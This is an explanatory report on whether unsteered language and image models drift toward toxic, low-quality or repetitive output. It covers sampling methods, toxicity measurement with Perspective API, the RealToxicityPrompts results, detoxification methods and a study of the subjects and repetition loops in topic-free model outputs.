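# Whether generative models drift toward harmful or low-quality output when nothing steers them

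## What an unsteered generative model is and how drift is measured

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other media by drawing from a probability distribution, which its developers have fitted to a large body of examples. The language models behind chatbots generate text, and Stable Diffusion generates images. While fitting the distribution, developers measure only how well the model's predictions match the examples, and this measure includes no preference for kindness over cruelty or for good prose over bad. Many people suspect that such a model would slide toward abuse, sensation or nonsense without constant correction. Experiments can test this, but the result depends a good deal on what counts as correction and what counts as sliding.

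### How a model turns probabilities into output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program produces text by picking the next token, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in its training data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards.

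The rule for picking each token is not part of the model, but it affects the quality of the text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared several rules on GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Searching for the most probable continuation produced bland text that became repetitive. Pure sampling, which draws each token with the probability the model gives it, produced text that became incoherent. Both count as degenerate text. They attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often.

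Two adjustments deal with the tail. Temperature divides the model's raw score u for each token by a number t before the scores become probabilities:

P(token k) = exp(uₖ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's own probabilities, while a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.9, then drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the strict sense, unsteered text is sampled from a base model at temperature 1 without dropping any tokens, and few people ever see it.

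Most image generators work by diffusion. Developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. The network takes the text prompt as an extra input at every step. A setting called guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, much as a low temperature reduces variety in text. Here too, the basic training objective measures closeness to the data and has no term for what the pictures show.

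### Why the data should set the rate

The measure of fit for language models is cross-entropy, the average of −log P_model(x) over texts x from the training data. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard way of splitting it:

cross-entropy = H(data) + KL(data ‖ model)

H(data) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution matches the data's, and a model that reached this minimum would produce harmful text exactly as often as the data contains it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic. A model that matched that corpus perfectly would produce a toxic document about once in 23 attempts.

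Real models are not perfect imitations, but a weaker version of the argument survives. It comes from a calculation that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use for another purpose. Take any class of texts A, multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. At s = 1 the slope of the loss with respect to s is

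P_model(A) − P_data(A)

If the model produces A too often, lowering s slightly reduces the loss, and if it produces A too rarely, raising s slightly does. A model that can make this adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss must therefore produce A at the right overall rate. Kalai and colleagues apply this argument to texts whose probability exceeds a certain threshold, but the algebra is the same for abusive texts. The training objective therefore penalizes producing too much abuse as well as too little.

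The phrase "capable of this adjustment" is the weak point, because a model can only turn down a class of texts that it can tell apart from the rest. Falsehood is hard to tell apart, unlike swearing, and Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will produce errors even when the training data contains none. They use birthdays as an example because no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Output can therefore be less accurate than the data even when nothing pulls the model toward error.

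*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the matching argument. The study used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training data is public. As the argument predicts, text that the models produced from an empty prompt or a neutral instruction was closer to the training data than their continuations of existing documents were. The test does not measure harm, however. It is also lenient, because it compares each output only with the most similar passage in the corpus. A model that wrote only recipes would pass if the corpus contained similar recipes.

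Post-training optimises something other than fit to the data, so the matching argument can't be used to predict how an assistant will behave. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions are well calibrated. They contrast such models with post-trained ones, whose training may depart from the cross-entropy objective.

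### Where people intervene

Steering is any deliberate intervention to change what a model produces. Post-training changes the model itself. Instructions from the developer or user change the text that the model continues, and so does the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks user and assistant turns and puts the model into its assistant role. Decoding methods, such as lowering the temperature or banning certain words, change the probabilities used to choose each word. A filter can block a finished output.

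Developers select the data before training a model. OpenAI collected GPT-2's corpus from links that Reddit users had posted, but excluded forums on a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive ones. Other developers, including Google and DeepMind, have removed documents that a toxicity classifier flagged (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*).

Whether a model needs steering depends partly on whether selecting its training data counts as steering. Suppose a developer trains a base model only on encyclopaedia articles, then samples from it at temperature 1. By the matching argument, abuse will be rare. Whether steering prevented the abuse or the model needed none is purely a matter of definition. Training on a raw web crawl wouldn't avoid the problem, since even that contains only what people chose to publish and what the crawler happened to reach.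 It is clearer to treat data selection as its own category and ask separately what a model does with the data it has and whether a good choice of data would make the later interventions unnecessary. Whether steering is required depends on which of these questions is meant.

### A rate is not a drift

Suppose a model produces a bad output with probability p each time, independently of the other times. All n outputs are fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad output is

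1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each output independently has a 1% chance of being harmful or low-quality, the chance of at least one such output is 22% over 25 outputs, 63% over 100, and 99.996% over 1,000. This chance rises with the number of outputs even though the model does not change.

The best-known studies of toxicity use measures that rise with the number of outputs sampled. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and reported how often at least one of the 25 was toxic ("toxicity probability") and the average of the highest score among them ("expected maximum toxicity"). For GPT-2 without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. Toxicity probability can't be safely converted into the share of outputs that are toxic, because some prompts are riskier than others. A toxicity probability of 0.5 would mean that 2.7% of outputs were toxic if every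 prompt carried the same risk, but 50% if half the prompts always led to toxic text and the other half never did. That share is the more useful figure, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists it beside the other two measures as the "toxic fraction".

A low rate of harmful output can still matter in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and arrives at one harmful output a day. That is the correct average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because multiplying the number of queries by the risk per query approximates that probability only when the product is well below 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a model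 can pass a small test and still fail once it handles billions of requests. These are good reasons for a company to install filters, but they are not evidence that the model tends toward harm, since a model with any risk above zero will eventually produce a harmful output.

Drift is a systematic movement of content in one direction over repeated steps, so that p itself rises or falls. The steps may be tokens in one long text, turns in a conversation, or rounds in which one output becomes the next input. Detecting drift requires scoring the content at each step and checking whether it moves. If outputs from many different starting points move toward the same kind of content, that content is an attractor.

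One well-measured form of drift is a change in the model's uncertainty. The entropy of generated text is the average of −log P over the tokens the model produces, and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that entropy changes as the text gets longer, whereas a perfectly calibrated model's entropy would stay constant. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the models generated more text, while their loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end.

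The usual explanation is that in training a model's predictions always follow human text, whereas in generation they follow its own output. One odd token makes the context unfamiliar, the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors accumulate. In theory a model with a small error ε can be off by as much as ε + √(εt) at step t, so drift is possible but not inevitable. On Wikipedia passages and stories, Cao and colleagues found almost no improvement with size in two older model families and only slow improvement in two newer ones. Improvement was faster on code. At the rate their simplified theory predicts for stories, cutting the miscalibration to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning (a form of post-training) both reduced the entropy, but they also reduced diversity.

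Base models do drift when they run for long enough. The matching argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to contexts that come from the data. The drift in this case is toward incoherence. A rise in entropy does not by itself show a rise in abuse, and one would have to measure both to learn whether they ever occur together.

### Measuring harm, quality and sensationalism

Much of the evidence on harm comes from one classifier, Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, provides for free. It gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1 for being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and researchers commonly call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that use it to evaluate language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat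 the old measurements.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the classifier has scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that it misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. It scores only the first 501 characters of an input, so it would miss drift that began later. It also does worse on machine-generated text. Gehman and colleagues agreed with its ratings on 88% of human-written web documents but on 80% of GPT-2's outputs.

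Researchers disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set of texts that was half toxic. If they are right, a score of 0.5 only means that a text is equally typical of toxic and non-toxic texts. If 2% of a model's outputs were toxic, an output that scored 0.5 would have about a 2% chance of being toxic, and one that scored 0.9 about a 16% chance. Measured toxicity rates of a few per cent could then consist largely of false positives.

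Comparisons across years are even less reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, the number above the threshold had dropped from about 22,000 to under 12,000, though the text had not changed. Rescoring the outputs of 37 language models also changed their ranking. When developers filter the training data with the same classifier that later grades the model, the kinds of toxic text it misses stay in the training data and also go uncounted in the model's output.

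Several measures each capture part of low quality. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P per token. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, because text with much lower perplexity tends to repeat itself and text with much higher perplexity tends to be incoherent. Counting repeated phrases detects loops directly. Self-BLEU compares each output with the model's other outputs, so it detects similarity between texts that are individually fine. Human ratings are the usual check on all of these measures, but a rater who sees only one text at a time cannot detect that similarity.

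Sensationalism has no comparable standard measure. Researchers can use clickbait classifiers, word lists for emotional intensity, or ratings by people or another language model, but these methods may disagree. A toxicity score is a poor substitute because a sensational headline, such as one promising a miracle cure, can be polite.

### The claims to test

People arguing about what models do when nobody steers them often conflate three claims. The first is that models mirror their data, so harmful text should appear in default output (what a model produces when the prompt asks for nothing in particular) about as often as in the training data, and that rate should stay the same. The second is that models drift toward harm, which requires the rate to rise over repeated steps although nobody asked for it. The third is that models drift toward the generic, so variety shrinks from step to step,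 which could happen while the text becomes more polite. A toxicity probability of 0.5 over 25 outputs can't distinguish between the first two claims, because a fixed rate is enough to produce it.

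## Toxic text from web-trained models given no prompt

The usual evidence that language models turn abusive on their own is a 2020 experiment by Gehman and colleagues. They had five base models generate text from nothing but a start-of-text marker. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on about 7,000 books. GPT-2 was about the same size but was trained on web pages. GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger and was trained on a mix of web text, books and Wikipedia. The other two were Salesforce's CTRL in two settings. Each of CTRL's training documents began with a tag naming its source, so that users could request a kind of text by starting with its tag. Gehman and colleagues ran CTRL once with the tag for web links and once with the tag for Wikipedia, and called the second version CTRL-WIKI.

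Researchers had each model generate 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API. They then drew random batches of different sizes from each model's passages and averaged the highest scores across batches. This average exceeded 0.5 in batches of 100 passages or fewer for all five models, and exceeded 0.9 in batches of 1,000 for most of them.

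These results are less alarming when expressed as a rate per passage. GPT-2 had a 0.33 chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25. Setting 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ equal to 0.33 gives p ≈ 1.6%, or about one passage in 63. This conversion is valid because every passage starts from the same marker and so has the same risk. At that rate, a batch of 100 has an 80% chance of containing a toxic passage, meaning one that scores above 0.5. GPT-2-medium, which is about three times larger, had a 0.45 chance in 25, or 2.4% per passage. Gehman and colleagues conclude that size has only a minor effect, but that fits their results with prompts better than it fits these two rates.

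RealToxicityPrompts calls the phenomenon "neural toxic degeneration", which suggests that the output gets worse over time. The experiment could not detect such a decline, because each passage was generated independently and ended after 20 tokens, and nobody scored the later tokens separately from the earlier ones. The experiment measures the rate of toxic output, and the obvious place to look for the cause is the training data.

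### Toxic text in the training data

GPT-1 generated fewer passages than the other models before reaching high toxicity scores. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 sentences from its book corpus, and 9.1% scored as toxic. The examples they print are from fiction, and in one a character shouts insults at a rival. GPT-3's results resembled GPT-2's despite the difference in size, and OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to be similar to GPT-2's.

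CTRL-WIKI was clearly the least toxic. Gehman and colleagues write that it was trained only on Wikipedia, but their appendix describes a single CTRL trained on Wikipedia, web text and books. If the appendix is right, the same network's toxicity varied with one tag at the start. This would mean that, even without an ordinary prompt, the toxicity rate of a model trained on mixed data depends on which part of the data the opening token points to.

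The team also scored the web text in GPT-2's corpus and in OpenWebText, a public replica that other researchers had built by the same method. Each had about 8 million documents. The toxic share was 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus, despite OpenAI's blocklist, and 2.1% in the replica. For comparison, the team cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive.

The replica records where each document came from. At least 3% of its documents, some 212,000, came from links posted in Reddit communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. Because the two corpora overlap, Gehman and colleagues could trace some of these documents into GPT-2's training data, including at least 40,000 shared on a restricted pro-Trump forum and 4,000 shared on a banned white-nationalist one. News sites with poor records for accuracy also had a larger share of toxic documents than reliable sites did (a rank correlation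 of −0.35). These counts are lower bounds because the records of who posted what are incomplete.

This is good evidence that the models acquired their toxicity from the data, but it is correlational, because the four models and two tags differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The team's later training runs are much stronger evidence because they changed only the data.

### Ordinary prompts that were not ordinary

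Most citations of the study concern its second part, in which the models continued human-written sentences. The team split about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText in half and used the first halves, which averaged about 12 tokens, as prompts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25 was as follows.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
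| GPT-3 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL-WIKI | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Many of the "non-toxic" prompts behind the first column came from toxic sentences, so the column does not prove that models turn innocent text into abuse, though people often read it that way. Because toxic sentences are rare on the web, the researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, which made half of them toxic. Only about 22,000 prompts were toxic on their own, so at least 28,000 of the 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts must be the clean first halves of toxic sentences. A model that imitated its data perfectly would often continue such a prompt with something toxic, because the original sentence did.

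This reading fits the 327 prompts for which every model, including the versions the team had tried to clean up, produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others ended in an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase, such as a remark that someone is "full", where the most likely next words are "of it" or a ruder version. It is hard to read the ruder version as evidence that a model drifts toward harm.

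Models differ from human writers, however, in how the toxicity of their text changes with the prompt. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a Google model that uses about 97 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters for any one token. The researchers took 10,000 of the same prompts, generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each, and plotted the toxicity of the continuations against that of the prompts. As the prompts became more toxic, the model's continuations closely followed, while the human continuations became slightly less toxic. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's tendency to echo its prompt, whereas toxic language in human writing is usually confined to one part of a sentence.

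Part of the contrast is probably an artefact of selecting sentences for toxicity. A toxic sentence with a clean first half must have a toxic second half, while one with a toxic first half need not. The selection therefore makes toxicity in one half look linked to its absence in the other, even if ordinary writing has no such link. The echoing still seems real. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more likely to swear after a prompt that contained swearing, though the correlation was weak (0.17).

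Echoing matters for drift because in a long text or a loop the model's output becomes its next prompt. Each sentence would make another with the same tone more likely, whether abusive or polite, so copying alone keeps toxicity roughly where it is. Toxicity would climb only if continuations were more toxic than their prompts on average, step after step, and a single-step test cannot establish that.

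### How researchers cleaned up GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tried five ways to make GPT-2 less toxic and, for comparison, trained a version to be more toxic. The implied rates below use the same conversion as before.

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic passage in 25, no prompt | Implied rate per passage | Toxic passage in 25, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 1.6% | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.23 |
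| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Training with toxicity labels | 0.26 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 1.5% | 0.39 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 1.3% | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.2–0.5% | 0.17 |

Further training continues the original next-token training on other documents. The team ranked OpenWebText by toxicity and trained GPT-2 for three passes on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents. They then did the same, again starting from the original GPT-2, with a similar number of the most toxic ones. The two runs differed only in their documents, yet the model trained on toxic documents produced toxic passages at about 25 times the rate of the other. In this report's terms, the method is closer to data selection than to steering, since nothing in the objective rewards politeness.

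Both versions predicted held-out web text almost as well as the original, with perplexity rising from 18.0 to about 18.5 in each case. This is a practical weakness in the matching argument, because a large error in how often something rare appears adds very little to the loss, so training may not correct it very precisely.

GPT-2's 1.6% toxicity rate does not show that the model is cleaner than its corpus, where 4.3% of documents are toxic, because the first figure is for short passages and the second is for whole documents. Practically every document used to train the toxic version scored about 0.5 or higher, yet only a tenth of the 20-token passages it generated were toxic. Incomplete learning may account for some of that gap, and the rest presumably arises because toxic documents contain many harmless stretches. A fair comparison would use human-written passages of the same length from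 the openings of documents.

For the labelled version, the researchers put a toxic or non-toxic tag in front of each document in a random sample, trained on the result, and then started every generation with the non-toxic tag. This is CTRL's method on a much smaller scale, and it achieved little. Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic documents and raises or lowers the model's raw score for that token accordingly before sampling, without changing the model itself. The word filter is cruder still and sets the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero. The filter only lowered the rate from 1.6% to 1.3%, so either most flagged passages didn't need the listed words or other offensive words took their place.

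PPLM, short for "plug and play language model", changes the network's internal activations before each token is picked. A small toxicity classifier scores the activations, and the program calculates which changes would lower that score, then makes several small changes in that direction. This took 14 seconds per passage, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. The comparison with the other methods is not quite fair, because the team ran PPLM on GPT-2-medium, restricted it to the ten likeliest tokens at each step, and sampled 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If the unprompted figure also rests on batches of 10, the implied rate is 0.5% rather than 0.2%. Both rates are well below the 2.4% for GPT-2-medium without PPLM.

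Later methods do better at less cost. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, start from Bayes' rule:

P(next token | text so far, non-toxic) ∝ P(next token | text so far) · P(non-toxic | text so far, next token)

The first factor on the right is the language model's ordinary prediction. The second is the chance that the whole text will be non-toxic if that token comes next, and calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. Weng and colleagues instead train a much simpler statistical model, for which the sum is easy to compute, to imitate the language model. On GPT-2-large, their method cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 0.254 to 0.016, and generation took only about 1.1 times as long. They also tested a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse texts. It cut the chance to 0.026 but made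 the text more uniform, lowering the entropy of the continuations from 52 to 40, while their own method left entropy unchanged.

None of these methods eliminated toxic output. Gehman and colleagues suggest that toxicity remained after further training because models may have memorized toxic text or because such text may be harder to unlearn. That is possible, but the further training used 150,000 documents, about 2% of the corpus, and it would be surprising if so little had erased the effects of all earlier training.

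### What the classifier counts as toxic

When toxicity rates are near 1%, Perspective API's false positives can outnumber the genuine cases, as some of Gehman and colleagues' examples show. One passage from CTRL-WIKI scored 0.80 for describing, in a flat, encyclopaedic tone, an object decorated with three penises. Another scored 0.72 because it quotes a reviewer's rude opinion of a television character. Both passages imitate Wikipedia faithfully, and neither abuses anyone in the conversation.

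Gehman and colleagues also checked their own texts for the classifier's bias against African American English, using a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be in that dialect. Toxicity scores rose with that likelihood, with correlations of 0.16 for the prompts, 0.21 for the human continuations and 0.15 for GPT-2's unprompted passages. These correlations are weak (0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation), so dialect can't explain most of the measured toxicity. They also can't be used to distinguish wrongly flagged texts from rude ones, but they do show that the bias carries over from human writing to generated text.

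Gehman and colleagues point out that a developer who uses the classifier to choose "non-toxic" training documents will discard a disproportionate amount of writing by African Americans. The model may then serve those speakers worse. Its toxicity score would still improve, but part of that improvement could come from the model writing less often in certain dialects or about certain people.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, face the same difficulty. They looked for the words in prompts that contributed most to highly toxic output and found many nouns for racial and sexual minorities, which they describe as potent triggers. But they used Perspective API to identify the toxic outputs, and a classifier that rates text as more toxic when it contains those nouns would produce a similar pattern even if the models treated every group alike.

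*TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as judge, which avoids the problem of the classifier changing between versions. A judge model may handle quotation and context better, but it has its own biases, and its scores aren't comparable with the earlier classifier scores.

### Rates in newer base models

Directly comparable measurements of newer models are scarce. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, still uses GPT-2, partly because it takes little compute to run and partly because it is the field's standard benchmark model.

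*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the unprompted test. Gao and colleagues trained two 1.6-billion-parameter models on filtered web text, one in the standard way and one with each document's web domain placed before it for the first 90% of training. They then sampled 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens from the opening marker alone. Starting from Wikipedia's domain name instead lowered the average toxicity of both models, and lowered it more for the one trained with domain names. This matches the CTRL-WIKI result from five years earlier, though with a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify. The results don't show whether the overall rate has changed, because Gao and colleagues report average scores rather than the share of toxic passages, and they sampled at temperature 0.7, which favours likelier and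 perhaps blander text.

Weng and colleagues compared model generations using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.254 for GPT-2-large, from 2019, and 0.23 for Gemma 2B, a Google model from 2024. Both figures imply a rate of at least 1% per continuation. On this evidence, five years of development made little difference. But the team used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2-large and only 1,000 for Gemma, and copied many of their other baselines from earlier papers. As a result, PPLM appears in their table to double GPT-2's toxicity, to 0.518, and further training on non-toxic text appears to raise it to 0.360. The most likely explanation is that different versions of Perspective API scored different rows. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) avoids this by rescoring every baseline, but uses only the hardest prompts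 from the set, on the grounds that base toxicity on the rest is already low.

Zhang and colleagues report the worst-looking recent figures, with a "toxicity probability" on non-toxic prompts of 20% to 22% for the base versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 10% for the older Bloom 7B. Their definition makes it doubtful that a fifth of all outputs were toxic, which would be a large increase on GPT-2. They describe the number as an average toxicity score, but on toxic prompts Llama's is 98.75% while its expected maximum score is 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. If the number is instead the usual chance of at least one toxic output in 25, then 20% corresponds to about 1% per output, close to what Weng and colleagues found for Gemma 2B.

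The comparison between base and post-trained models in the same data is easier to trust because one method produced both sets of figures. On non-toxic prompts, post-training lowered Llama 3.1's score from 20% to 3% and Mistral's from 22% to 5%. On toxic prompts, the post-trained versions still scored 63% and 79%, compared with about 99% for the base models.

A reasonable guess, therefore, is that around 1% of short passages from base models up to 2024 would be flagged as toxic, with or without a harmless prompt, and that a good part of those flags would probably be false positives. That guess may not hold for the largest base models of 2025 and 2026. Their developers may have filtered the training data more heavily, and the web text they were trained on contains far more chatbot output, including refusals.

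## What current language models write when given no topic

Gehman and colleagues scored unprompted passages for toxicity but not for subject. A model could score well on toxicity and still write only advertisements or exam questions, so we need separate evidence of what models write about. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models with as little prompting as possible.

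The 16 models belong to four families: GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek from the Chinese company of the same name. They date from 2024 and 2025 and have between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Kwon and Zou wrote 36 openings that name no subject, such as "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "I want to talk about something." and "This article presents", along with bare punctuation marks. A program picked one opening at random for each output, and the model continued it for up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and no chat template. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models tested, then labelled each output with a broad subject and a narrower one.

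### Subjects by model family

Most of the output was coherent, and Kwon and Zou counted 123 subjects with at least 50 outputs each, including cooking, law, archaeology and fashion. Each model family favored different subjects. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics another 24.6%. Together, the two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's output and 19.9% of DeepSeek's, and Llama had the lowest share. Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek had the largest share of religious text, though it was only 4.6% of its output, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

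The exact percentages depend on the labeller. When models from Google and Anthropic relabelled about 33,000 of the outputs, all three labellers agreed on 63%. But the main pattern held, since every labeller put more than half of GPT-OSS's output under programming or mathematics.

The openings are not entirely neutral. "Let's think step by step." is a natural first line for a worked solution, and "This study analyzes" is a natural start to an abstract. Openings like the second produced more text about medicine and biology. But bare punctuation marks also led mostly to mathematics and programming, which they seem unlikely to suggest.

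Kwon and Zou suppose that the subjects reflect the training data, and that Qwen, for instance, learned from a great many exam questions. This is plausible, but the developers have not published the data, so outsiders can't compare its subject shares with those of the output. If it is true, the relevant data would have to be material that developers added on purpose, before or during post-training, because programming and mathematics certainly don't make up half of ordinary web text. Model size seems to have little effect on the subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical subject shares, the two GPT-OSS models scored 0.94 against each other, although one is six times larger.

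How often a model writes about a subject does not measure its ability in that subject. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its outputs, but it does not necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks than the other families.

### Post-trained models without the chat template

The experiment removed the chat template, but all 16 models had gone through post-training, which steers their output more deeply. The template also matters a good deal, since the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted to discuss when Kwon and Zou put the same openings inside it. The 256,000 outputs therefore come from a setup between a base model and an assistant, which few people use in practice.

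Davydov and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved the output of the small SmolLM models further from their pretraining data. They interpreted this as greater novelty, but they compared the output only with the pretraining data, so the shift could also come from imitating the instruction data.

A larger gap for the question of harm is that Kwon and Zou report no rate of harmful output. They label output by subject, so a sadistic story would count as literature and a racist tirade perhaps as politics. They inspected part of the released data by hand, used exact-match filters to remove sensitive words, and warn that offensive text may remain. Running a toxicity classifier on the released files would therefore underestimate the rate of harmful output by an unknown amount. Rerunning the published code and scoring the raw output would be better.

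The paper does document one kind of harm, which is that some outputs leaked personal information through links to social-media accounts or email addresses. The reported share is 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all outputs or only of those that had fallen into repetition. Many of the links were dead or invented, but one Llama output gave a Facebook and an Instagram address that both still worked in January 2026. If the model copied them from its training data, this is harm by mirroring, because the model reproduced a person's details from the web without being asked for them.

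### How text falls into a loop

The links appeared in repetitive text, and repetition is the most common failure in these outputs. Holtzman and colleagues described the two-part mechanism behind it in 2019.

A program that always picks the most likely next token does not write like a person. Human text is full of words that a model rates as improbable, because a writer who used only the words readers expected would have nothing to tell them. Text made of the most likely tokens consists of stock phrases, which are the phrases most likely to recur.

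The second part begins once a phrase has come back. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to a phrase rises each time the phrase appears, and that this held for the great majority of phrases they tried. A toy calculation shows why even a good predictor would behave this way. Suppose one document in 10,000 is of a repetitive kind, such as a chant or a broken web page, where each sentence has a 99% chance of being a copy of the one before. In every other document the chance is 1%. By Bayes' rule, after k repeats in a row the odds that the document is repetitive are

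odds = (1 / 10,000) × 99ᵏ

The chance of another repeat is then 1% at the start, 2% after one repeat, 50% after two and 98% after three. From that point, a program that always picks the most likely token will repeat the sentence forever. The prediction is reasonable, since a text with the same sentence four times in a row probably does continue with a fifth. The error was in choosing the words that produced the first repeats.

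Sampling helps at both stages. It makes the first repeats rarer, because the program draws from many candidates, and it leaves some chance of escaping the loop at every later token. The size of the second effect depends on whether the chance of escape holds steady. If it stayed at 10% per repeat, only about one loop in 200 would last for 50 more repeats. If it started at 50% and halved with each repeat, 29% of loops would never end.

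Nucleus sampling can make a loop impossible to leave. With a cutoff of 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only one that can be picked. Once every token in the repeated phrase reaches that probability, sampling always picks the most likely token. This may well be why more than 96% of the loops in Kwon and Zou's data ran until the token limit. Pure sampling avoids this problem, but it brings back the incoherence that nucleus sampling was meant to fix.

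### How often loops occur and what they contain

Kwon and Zou counted a loop when a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the output. Loops appeared in 6.8% of outputs, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. The repeated phrase averaged 186 characters, so it was usually a sentence or more.

Loops also began late, on average about 3,000 characters into DeepSeek's texts and between 6,000 and 7,000 into those of Qwen and GPT-OSS. A test that stops after 20 tokens would miss nearly all of them. These averages do not show whether the risk of looping grows with length, because many texts end on their own before a loop could start. Texts on many subjects fall into loops and hardly any get out, which makes repetition an attractor. It is a weak one, since about 93% of outputs finished or reached the limit without looping.

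The repeated text is mostly banal. Kwon and Zou searched the loops for four polite phrases, including "let me know" and "feel free to", and found at least one in 27.8% of Qwen's loops, 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, 14.6% of Llama's and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. In one example, the model repeatedly thanks the user, offers more help and wishes them a fantastic day. Most of GPT-OSS's other loops consist of formatting, such as empty code blocks. Some of Llama's are invitations to follow an account on Facebook. The polite phrases must come largely from post-training, which evidently still shapes the output without the chat template. A base model would be less likely to get stuck on them.

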